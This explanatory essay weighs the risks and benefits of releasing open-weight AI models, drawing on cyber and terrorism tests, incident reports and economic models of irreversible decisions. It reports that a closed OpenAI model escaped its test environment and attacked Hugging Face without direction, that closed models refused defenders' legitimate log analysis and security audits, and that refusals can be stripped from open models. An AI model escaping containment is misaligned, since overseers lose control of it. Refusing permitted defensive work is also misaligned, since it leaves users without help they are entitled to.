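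The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers face those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Kimi K3 may therefore be more useful to a criminal than the closed models, even though it is weaker.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. No one was defending it, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had ensured there was a route through it. The models also began with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. One success in ten under these conditions is evidence of ability, but it can't be used as Δs in the formula.

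According to a separate set of tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released during most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Defenders who can use the best closed models have roughly the length of this gap to prepare before attackers can download something similar.

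Open models are also cheap to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker with $85 could run it about 70 times. Low prices can raise the number of attempts even when a model does little to help each one succeed.

GLM-5.3 went further than Kimi K3 within weeks. Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders five months earlier because of its cyber abilities. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known V8 flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. In a second test, using open-source projects, it took full control of a program's execution in 4% of tasks, against 6% for Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2.

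In another experiment that Vonk describes, a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and supervised it for less than an hour. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is closer to a real attack than the benchmarks are, because nobody had told the model where the flaws were, but the experiment took place on a test machine and harmed no one.

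Cyberattacks are easier to test than terrorism because researchers can run the whole attack on a computer. For terrorism, they have to judge written answers. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The pilot covered 26 of the full benchmark's 152 kinds of misuse. Each model got one written request at a time, with no follow-up questions or second attempts after a refusal.

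About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The models fully refused 57% of requests and warned about the danger but still answered another 15%. They complied with 17% of requests that openly mentioned a harmful aim, but with 42% of the same requests when the stated purpose was research.

Two of the 27 models were open models altered to remove their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Among the unaltered models, openness poorly predicted behaviour. The safest were Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi. However, anyone can remove Falcon3's refusals, while Claude's users can at most try to get around its refusals through prompting.

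The pilot shows what models will write, and probably understates it, because a real user can rephrase a question or ask again. It does not show that a reader could carry out the instructions. Someone planning an attack also has to obtain materials, avoid the police and stay committed for weeks or months, and an answer graded as helpful may change their chance of success a lot or hardly at all.

### What attackers have done

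There is much less evidence of actual harm. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published one of the most detailed cases. A Chinese-speaking hacker had tried to break into more than 460 targets, partly by hand and partly with an AI agent running on DeepSeek.

The hacker had also set up tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was the hacker's. The hacker's recovered sessions with Anthropic's tool contained little more than connection tests. Unit 42 plausibly infers, from the files the hacker left behind, that restrictions on the Western models probably led the hacker to choose DeepSeek, which had fewer.

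In the session that Unit 42 reconstructed, the agent worked through the early stages of an attack without further instructions. It looked for software with a known flaw, abandoned one product as unpromising and chose another. It sampled about 100 of some 25,000 exposed systems, checked around 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. It failed to break into any of the three because their owners had required a login on the pages it needed. Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes.

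All the damage that Unit 42 could attribute to a particular method came from the hacker's manual work. The hacker used conventional scripts to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. When the hacker told the agent to start a file server, it used the wrong folder and exposed the hacker's tools, passwords and target lists, which let Unit 42 see them.

The hacker did not download any open weights, although people often cite the case as an example of what they make possible. The agent reached DeepSeek through the company's own paid interface, where DeepSeek could have refused the requests or closed the account. The case does illustrate that attackers turn to the least restrictive supplier. If DeepSeek had blocked the hacker, the obvious next choice would have been its published weights, which no one could have stopped the hacker from using.

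GLM-5.3 is a better test of what happens after a release because its weights were public and it was unusually capable. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, summarises Nathan Lambert's 6 October assessment that, more than a month after the release, no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert considers this a reason to doubt the case for banning open models.

A month without a known wave of attacks counts against predictions of an immediate one. But a month is short, and attacks with a privately run model are hard to trace because the developer has no logs. An investigator who recovers malicious code usually can't tell which model wrote it. Criminals may also use open models in ways that don't produce a single spectacular attack. Saxe, a security specialist, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most cybercrime has no single bottleneck, and that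 private AI agents could speed up many stages of it at once.

Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 terrorist plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an assistant, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The total covers AI tools in general, so it can't be used to estimate the harm from open weights. The attacks might also have succeeded without AI.

### How outsiders benefit from open models

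In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. The intruder collected passwords and access keys, and over a weekend it moved from one group of machines to others. It worked faster than any human could, and the company's log of its actions contained more than 17,000 events.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team first tried to analyse the log with leading closed models. The requests included large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the passwords the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, while such work usually takes days.

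Hugging Face's users, whose accounts and data were at risk, gained the most, and few of them had any part in choosing GLM-5.2. But the open model only saved time. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion with other AI tools, and its staff could have read the log without GLM-5.2, though more slowly.

According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), the intruder was a closed OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked Hugging Face without human direction. So closed models can harm outsiders too, and in this case an open model helped limit the harm.

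Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face and whose business depends on open models, argues from the incident that attackers already ignore safeguards and that open models are the fastest way to give defenders the same abilities (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The company's own account of the incident is more cautious. It advises defenders to prepare a capable model they can run themselves, but adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

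Other defenders have had the same problem. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a software team that asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check its own product for security flaws, and both refused. Closed developers could reduce the problem by verifying who their customers are. Anthropic already offers its Mythos models, which have fewer cyber restrictions, to vetted organisations. But a company under attack doesn't have time to apply, and small companies may not qualify.

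Open models can also help before an attack happens. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Zhipu says it has used its technology to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. Everyone who uses those projects benefits once the maintainers have fixed the flaws and the users have installed the fixes. Zhipu's figure counts the flaws found, so it doesn't show how many have been fixed.

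People who never use a model can benefit when others use it to find software flaws, even if its weights aren't open. Anthropic's trusted partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software with Claude Mythos Preview, which was never available for download. An open model also reaches defenders who have no partnership with a developer.

Privacy is another benefit that goes partly to people who never use the model. Hugging Face's log contained passwords, and none of them left the company because the team used its own machines. Patients benefit in the same way when a hospital analyses their medical records with a model on its own computers. But the same privacy protects criminals, because no developer can see their requests.

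Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work, and the results can help people who use closed models. AISI has a team that does this kind of research. Hossain and colleagues needed the weights to test 21 models as thoroughly as they did. Sirisha Rambhatla, a team member, calls open models "essential to AI research and accountability" in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

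Such research can also help attackers. In 2024, Andrew Arditi published a study of what makes models refuse requests, and other people used it to develop a common way of removing refusals. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether platforms should allow the resulting models.

Finally, competition from open models can lower prices for people who use only closed ones. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through prices. Existing customers' savings are a transfer from the developer, like the savings that Nagle and Yue estimated. But a lower price can also bring in new customers, and only the value created by these new sales should be weighed against the harm. If a closed service costs $1 to run and its price falls from $6 to $4, someone who values it at $5 now buys it. The sale creates $4 of value, of which the customer gets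 $1 and the developer $3.

Having several suppliers also protects people from losing a service. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report that users could get around Fable's cyber safeguards. Businesses that depended on either model, and their customers, would have been better off with an open model in reserve.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

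On 24 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, 25 companies and organisations published a letter in favour of open models, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. They admit that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in open models, as they do in open-source software.

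Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He agreed that open models widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely.

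Amodei's main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, as an example of how long this takes. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

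Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software used with open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The two sides also offer different kinds of evidence.

For cybersecurity, the letter's supporters can cite Hugging Face's investigation, a documented case of defensive work in which an open model helped after closed ones had refused. GLM-5.3's test results give some further support. By Zhipu's own figures, which Baptista and Chen report, it did slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much worse at turning flaws into attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). This makes it relatively better suited to defence, although attackers also have to find flaws before they can use them.

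Suppose that, in the invented ransomware example, criminals already make 500 attempts a year and 10% succeed. If defenders use the open model to cut the success rate to 9%, they prevent five successful attacks and save $15 million, five times the harm in the original example. A small improvement in defence can outweigh a larger improvement in attack because it applies to every attempt, not only those by new attackers.

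But this improvement happens only if defenders act. A small clinic may take months to install a fix, or may have no one who can run a model on its logs. Attackers can start using a new model the day it is released. No one has measured how much open models have lowered the success rate of real attacks, so the letter's claim about the overall balance rests mostly on the history of open-source software and a few cases.

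In July, CrowdStrike signed a letter that emphasised the benefits of open weights to defenders. By November its chief executive, George Kurtz, seemed less confident, saying at a conference that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails." He did not say that this outweighed the benefits.

Amodei's side has a good argument that biological attacks are harder to defend against than software attacks, but little evidence of harm. Defenders can copy a software fix to millions of machines in a day, but they have to test a vaccine on people, manufacture it and deliver it dose by dose. That difference doesn't depend on what AI can do. It is much less clear how much current open models would help an attacker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. In the terrorism pilot, 15 of the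 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information. Neither result shows that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

A pandemic could do so much damage that even tiny probabilities matter. In the invented example, suppose now that one in 10,000 of the 2,000 people tries to start a pandemic in a given year, that the model adds one chance in 1,000 of success, and that a pandemic costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, more than 100 times what defenders saved in the ransomware case. If the model adds only one chance in a million, the expected harm is $2 million a year, which is less than those savings. The answer depends almost entirely on p, the share of people who try, and Δs, the amount the model adds to their chance of success, and nobody has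 measured either for biological attacks.

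## Release that cannot be undone

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release once others have downloaded them. Moonshot, for example, could delete the Kimi K3.1 Pro files from its own page but not the copies on other people's computers.

Critics of open models often say that release cannot be undone, and some developers of these models agree. Staff of Zhipu, the company that develops GLM-5.3, co-wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which describes open-weight release as "one-directional".

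### What a developer gives up

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model, monitor its use, or repair every copy at once. When Anthropic improves a filter on its servers, all its customers get it immediately. When Zhipu improves GLM's safeguards, it has to publish a new version and hope that people install it. A hospital running the old version may neglect to update, and a criminal who prefers the old version has no reason to. Tse and colleagues add that a flaw in a popular open model spreads to the products others have built on it, and that even well-meant fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals. They conclude that developers should limit a model's dangerous abilities more strictly before an open release than before a closed one.

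Many users want this permanence. According to AISI, one benefit of open weights is that the provider can't change or discontinue a model that someone depends on.

The marginal risk from releasing a model is usually temporary, even though the release is permanent. Anyone can still download GPT-J, the model behind WormGPT, but it now adds almost nothing to what newer models can do. Being unable to undo a release matters while the model is better than the alternatives and defenders have not yet adapted to it.

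### The value of waiting

Economists first worked out how to treat irreversible decisions by studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, considered choices such as whether to build on a wild valley. Once people build, they can't get the valley back if it turns out to be precious. If they wait, they can still build later, when they may know more. The benefit of delaying an irreversible decision to learn more is called option value.

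Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for it. Let B₁ be the second-period benefit of developing the land and B₀ the benefit of preserving it, both uncertain at the start. The option value is

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the outcome and then picks the better choice. In the second, they have to pick whichever choice is better on average. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore it and choose as before. The result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

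The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose releasing a model yields benefits of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 25% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it causes harm of 60 in period two if it is available then. Before period two begins, tests will show whether the model is dangerous.

| Decision | Period one | Period two if safe (75%) | Period two if dangerous (25%) | Expected total |
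|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 10 | 10 − 60 = −50 | 5 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Release now and recall if dangerous | 10 | 10 | 0 | 17.5 |

Releasing now brings benefits of 20 and expected harm of 15, for a net value of 5. Waiting is worth more, at 7.5, even though it gives up all the benefits of period one. A simple comparison of the benefits and harms of releasing now would still favour release, because the net value is positive. If the developer could recall the model, immediate release would be worth 17.5, so irreversibility lowers its value by 12.5.

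Fisher's formula gives an option value of 7.5, because a developer who had to decide about period two without the test results would not release at all and would get nothing. OECD's *Quasi-option value* instead compares waiting, worth 7.5, with the best decision the developer could commit to today, worth 5, which gives an option value of 2.5. The second figure is more useful to a developer deciding whether to delay.

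Irreversible actions are not always wrong. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher never held that they were, and that immediate development can still be the best choice. In the example, if the possible harm were 40 instead of 60, releasing now would be worth 10 and would be better than waiting. The two choices are equally good when the harm is 50.

For waiting to be better than immediate release, the tests must also catch more than 80% of dangerous models. At exactly 80%, a developer who waits still has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model. This reduces the average value of waiting by 2.5, to 5, the same as immediate release.

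Testing before a release can be rushed. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through an interface on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published joint results on 23 July, which they called preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their cyber tests. The results came four days before the planned release, which was early enough to warn people but left little time to act on a worse result.

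### When a rival will release anyway

Developers often reply that someone else will soon publish an equivalent model, so holding back achieves nothing. This reply is strong if, in the example, a rival will release an equally capable model in period two whatever the tests show. If the first developer waits, the world gets benefits of 10 in period two and the same expected harm of 15, a net of −5. Releasing now still gives a net of 5, because it adds the benefits of period one and the expected harm is the same either way.

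Let r be the chance that the rival would release the model even if it were dangerous. Waiting is then worth 7.5 − 12.5r, which exceeds the 5 from immediate release only if r is below 20%. If r is one in three, for example, releasing immediately is better.

But the example overstates the loss from waiting because it assumes that nobody can use an unreleased model. A developer can offer it through an interface in the meantime, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If that provides 6 of the 10 in benefits in period one, waiting is worth 13.5 − 12.5r, which makes it the better choice unless the rival's chance, r, is above 68%. This threshold is much higher than before because closed access preserves some of the benefits of release.

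The reply also assumes that the rival's plans are fixed. A developer that waits can publish its test results, and the rival may take them seriously, particularly if the rival's government reads them. If this reduced the chance of a dangerous release from 100% to 10%, waiting would be worth 6.25 even with no interface. A developer that releases first may instead give the rival a model to fine-tune or to copy through distillation, or a reason to hurry. Two developers that each expect the other to release can both release a model that neither would have released alone.

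Several companies publish leading open-weight models, and one developer's misjudgement is enough to put a dangerous model on the internet. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. How certain it is that a rival will release a comparable model depends on what the model can do. If several open models already have an ability, or nearly have it, a rival's release is almost certain, and one more release adds little risk. This argument is much weaker for an ability that only the best closed models have. A rival may well reach it, but only after some months, and that delay is valuable if defenders use it.

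In the example where a rival is certain to release, waiting is better if an extra period of preparation reduces the harm from 60 to below 20. That is a large reduction, but if an interface provides a benefit of 6 in period one, the harm only has to fall below 44.

### Whether society learns by waiting or by using

Delay has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. Economists who study AI disagree about how that learning happens, and therefore about whether to wait.

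*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that one will never come.

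A sector should switch when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

The left side is the extra output from switching. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The brackets contain the loss from being stuck. In them, δ measures the damage, ρ is the discount rate, and gₙ and gₒ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies.

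The best path is to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the least dangerous sectors and speeding up later. In one illustration, people initially see a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, they put the chance at about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

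A better technology can spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its abilities, so a sector that is stuck with a faster-growing technology loses more. By the paper's formula, the first sectors adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors wait much longer. When the potential damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth speeds up adoption.

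Companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The ransomware case involves the same externality, but here it is worse because companies that switch early also deprive society of the chance to learn before the switch.

A delay of decades is hard to take literally for a technology that changes every few weeks, and Acemoglu and Lensman present the numbers only as an illustration. They also assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how little anyone uses the technology.

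Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that we can learn about a technology's harms before people use it, which he calls "lab learning". He argues that many harms appear only when people use a technology outside the lab, so waiting would not reveal them. Lab tests can show whether a drug damages the liver, but they can't easily show how a new social media algorithm will change the behaviour of millions of people.

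He compares the best level of early adoption with what the best level would be if nobody could learn anything. An optimist here is someone who, before learning more, expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, pessimists may adopt more |
| Through tests or time | No change | Optimists adopt less, pessimists make no change |

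The two papers' conclusions about irreversible technologies are closer than their reputations suggest. Both kinds of learning give an optimist facing an irreversible choice a reason for caution, though the papers differ on how much.

In a version of the two-period example, the possible harm of 60 is spread evenly, with 30 in each period. If tests can reveal the danger, waiting is worth 7.5 and immediate release is worth 5, as before. If only use can reveal it, nothing is learned by waiting, which is then worth 2.5. In Gans's model, the best choice in that case is to adopt at 75% of full scale in period one, which is worth about 5.3. Use at that scale gives a good chance of seeing the harm without committing everything.

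A developer can't release open weights to only three quarters of the world, because anyone who has the file can pass it on. If the developer has to choose between full release and no release, the better choice depends mostly on how much it can learn from tests. If it can learn only by releasing the weights, full release beats no release by 5 to 2.5. If it can learn enough from tests, waiting is better.

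Fisher and Hanemann had already discussed this in 1985, and thought the facts of each case should settle it. An oil company may have to drill off the Californian coast to find out whether there is oil there, but botanists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest. Fisher and Hanemann believed that environmental decisions were usually like the forest example, and added that even when developing is the only way to learn, a small amount of development may be enough.

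Dangerous abilities in AI are mostly of the second kind too. Before anyone publishes the weights, researchers can test whether a model writes working exploits and can fine-tune away its refusals. Criminal use is closer to the oil example, since no test shows how many people will try it. But a developer can learn a good deal about misuse from a closed service, where it can see the misuse and stop it. In Gans's terms, this is learning through use with reversible adoption, the case in which he most clearly recommends moving fast. In a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) advises running more small experiments while people can still limit the damage. That advice suits an interface better than a download.

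Earlier open releases also provide some of this knowledge. Since August, people have learned something about what attackers do with GLM-5.3, and developers of somewhat stronger models can use that information. This is probably the best argument for open weights based on learning from releases. It holds only if each model is not much more dangerous than the last and if someone can see the harm, which is difficult without logs.

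### How far open models trail closed ones

Defenders can use the lag between closed and open models to find flaws in their software, fix them and get users to install the fixes. In July 2026, the UK's AISI measured this lag for cyberattacks with two kinds of test.

The first consisted of 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could do 18 of them, while 25 required one to three years in the field, 19 required three to ten, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

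The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI combined these results into a lag of four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at cyberattacks even when it was new.

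The open models were also cheaper for the same work. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task but usually complied when the testers asked again.

AISI's earlier internal tests had found that open models lagged by six to ten months from January to September 2025, so the gap seemed to be shrinking. But the evidence has limits. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It had few simulated networks to test on, and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for a step or because it lost track of a long plan. The results cover only cyberattacks. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Mythos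 Preview and GPT-5.5 brought one of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI did not claim that open models would repeat that jump as quickly.

In Anthropic's exploit tests, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a broader index of cyber ability from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and puts GLM-5.3 where the best closed models stood six to seven months before. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that every publicly tested model scored zero on one very demanding test of long attacks at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of that test in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done so too.

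Measurements of general ability give similar or shorter lags. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the overall gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data on models up to October 2025. Raschka looked up the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score.

| Measurement | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
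| AISI | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | Open models in general | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

These figures don't show the lag narrowing steadily. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The lag also grows each day until a better open model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. For cyberattacks, a reasonable estimate of the lag is about six months, give or take two.

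Defenders may not get all of that time. The lag starts when a closed model becomes available, but a small company may not hear of the model for weeks, and the model may refuse to help, as Hugging Face discovered during an intrusion into its systems. Companies with early access, such as Anthropic's partners, get longer. Half a year is enough to fix a browser and send the update to its users, but often too short for a hospital to replace old equipment. It would be far too short for most defences against a new virus, and these cyber measurements don't show how long the lag is in biology.

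A company deciding whether to open its best closed model can also use the lag as a rough estimate of how soon a rival will publish an equivalent. Waiting would probably keep that ability from attackers for several months, though not for good. The value of those months depends on how many flaws defenders repair in that time, which nobody has measured.

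## Whether many releases draw down a shared safety margin

Developers usually decide on one release at a time, but fraud staff, police and software maintainers have to cope with every model already available. If their capacity is limited, a model that would do little harm on its own could do much more harm as the twentieth of its kind. This is the idea behind calling the risk from open weights a common-pool problem.

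Common-pool resources are rival, so the term fits open releases only if one release or misuse leaves less of something for other people. Copying the weights doesn't use them up. Maintaining open models takes people's limited time, but that is part of providing the models, not a risk. Releases and misuse could more plausibly use up defenders' time, public trust in digital content and the total risk a society will tolerate.

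### Defenders' time

Imagine that a country's response teams can handle 100 cyberattacks a month. An attack they handle costs the victim $10,000 on average, and one they can't get to costs $200,000.

| Attacks in a month | Handled | Not handled | Total harm | Harm from one more attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | $0.6 million | $10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | $1 million | $200,000 |
| 120 | 100 | 20 | $5 million | $200,000 |

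When there are 60 attacks a month, one more harms only its own victim, but at 100 it also takes a team away from another victim, whose attacker may have used a different model or no AI at all. Defenders' time therefore meets the depletion test only when the teams are close to their limit.

Teams that can handle 100 attacks a month can be overwhelmed even when the average is lower, because attacks don't arrive evenly. If attacks come at random and average 80 a month, more than 100 will arrive in about one month in 75. At an average of 90, that happens in about one month in seven. The ten extra attacks a month use up some of the safety margin, even though the teams still cope in most months.

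Police time for investigating child sexual abuse imagery is probably the clearest real case of a shared safety margin. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI-generated images may overwhelm law enforcement. Investigators who spend time trying to identify AI-generated children have less time to find real ones.

Response capacity is more like a road at rush hour than a fishery, though, because it recovers quickly. An overloaded response team builds up a backlog but catches up once attacks fall, unless staff have resigned in the meantime.

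Open models also differ from fishing boats, which only take fish, in that they can add to defenders' capacity. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to do in hours an investigation that usually takes days. If a release raised the number of attacks from 80 to 95 a month but let the same teams handle 130 instead of 100, the margin would grow from 20 to 35. Nobody knows whether releases so far have used up the margin or enlarged it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is little concrete evidence that most measures for making society more resilient work against AI-related harms.

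### Trust and tolerance

Open models make it harder to label AI-generated content. As Tse and colleagues explain, the provider of a closed model can add a watermark or a hidden tag to everything the model produces. People who run a model on their own computers can leave the label out, or fine-tune the model to stop producing one.

Suppose a fraudster imitates a woman's voice and persuades her father to send money. He will be less willing to believe the next call, even if it really is his daughter. Fraudsters use up trust much as boats deplete a shared fishery, leaving less for other fraudsters and for honest callers. Honest callers don't use it up, so for them it is a public good that fraud damages.

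Some of the trust people lose this way was misplaced, and they are safer without it. Closed models and ordinary editing software produce fakes too, so open weights can account for only part of the loss.

The third candidate, tolerated risk, would be rival if a government set a ceiling on it. If the ceiling on the yearly chance of a disaster were 5%, a developer whose model added 2 percentage points would leave 3 for everyone else. Without a ceiling, one developer's release doesn't restrict the next developer's, and the risk rises.

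No such ceiling exists for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that companies defined their limits by what a model can do and did not seem to limit the risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that companies' safety policies deal mostly with individual risks and often have no criteria for total risk.

In a looser sense, developers do draw on a shared margin, the public's patience. If one company's model contributed to a disaster, governments might restrict all developers, including the careful ones. One developer can therefore use up goodwill that the others rely on, but losing that goodwill costs developers business and may make everyone else safer.

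### When the harm is a public bad

A competing interpretation is that open models cause a public bad rather than use up a shared safety margin. If Z is the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic, every person i faces all of that risk, so zᵢ = Z. One person's exposure doesn't reduce another's, and increases it if the disease is contagious.

The two interpretations lead to different advice. If the problem is congestion, early releases do little harm, and a government can allow some releases or hire more responders. If each release adds to a public bad, the first may do as much harm as the tenth, and no number of releases is safe.

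| Harm | What one case leaves less of | Better description |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, data theft | Responders' time, when they are busy | Externality, with congestion |
| Generated abuse imagery | Investigators' time | Externality, with congestion |
| Faked voices and videos | Trust in genuine ones | Externality for the victim, public bad for everyone else |
| Engineered epidemic | Hospital beds, once people are ill | Public bad, followed by congestion |

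The idea of a shared safety margin fits frequent, moderate harms much better than rare catastrophes. A country may absorb 80 ransomware attacks a month without much trouble, but it can't absorb the first few engineered epidemics in the same way.

Tse and colleagues come closest to using such a margin in practice. They consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it and what it can do, and compare this exposure with what society can absorb, so the same model can be acceptable in one society but not in another. This is sensible, but developers can't apply it country by country, because weights that are safe enough for a country with good cyber defences will also reach countries without them. The framework also has no units, so developers have to make the comparison by overall judgement.

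### Judging a release by what it adds

Most assessments avoid the question of the total and ask only about a release's marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues did much to establish this approach in 2024. They asked anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to do six things:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
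3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They then checked seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left at least one of these steps incomplete. For example, one study showed that a language model could give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but the same information was on the internet.

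In their own analysis, they reached opposite conclusions about two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let people without technical skill make convincing pictures of a particular person, even though a Telegram bot had already produced over 100,000 such images with older methods.

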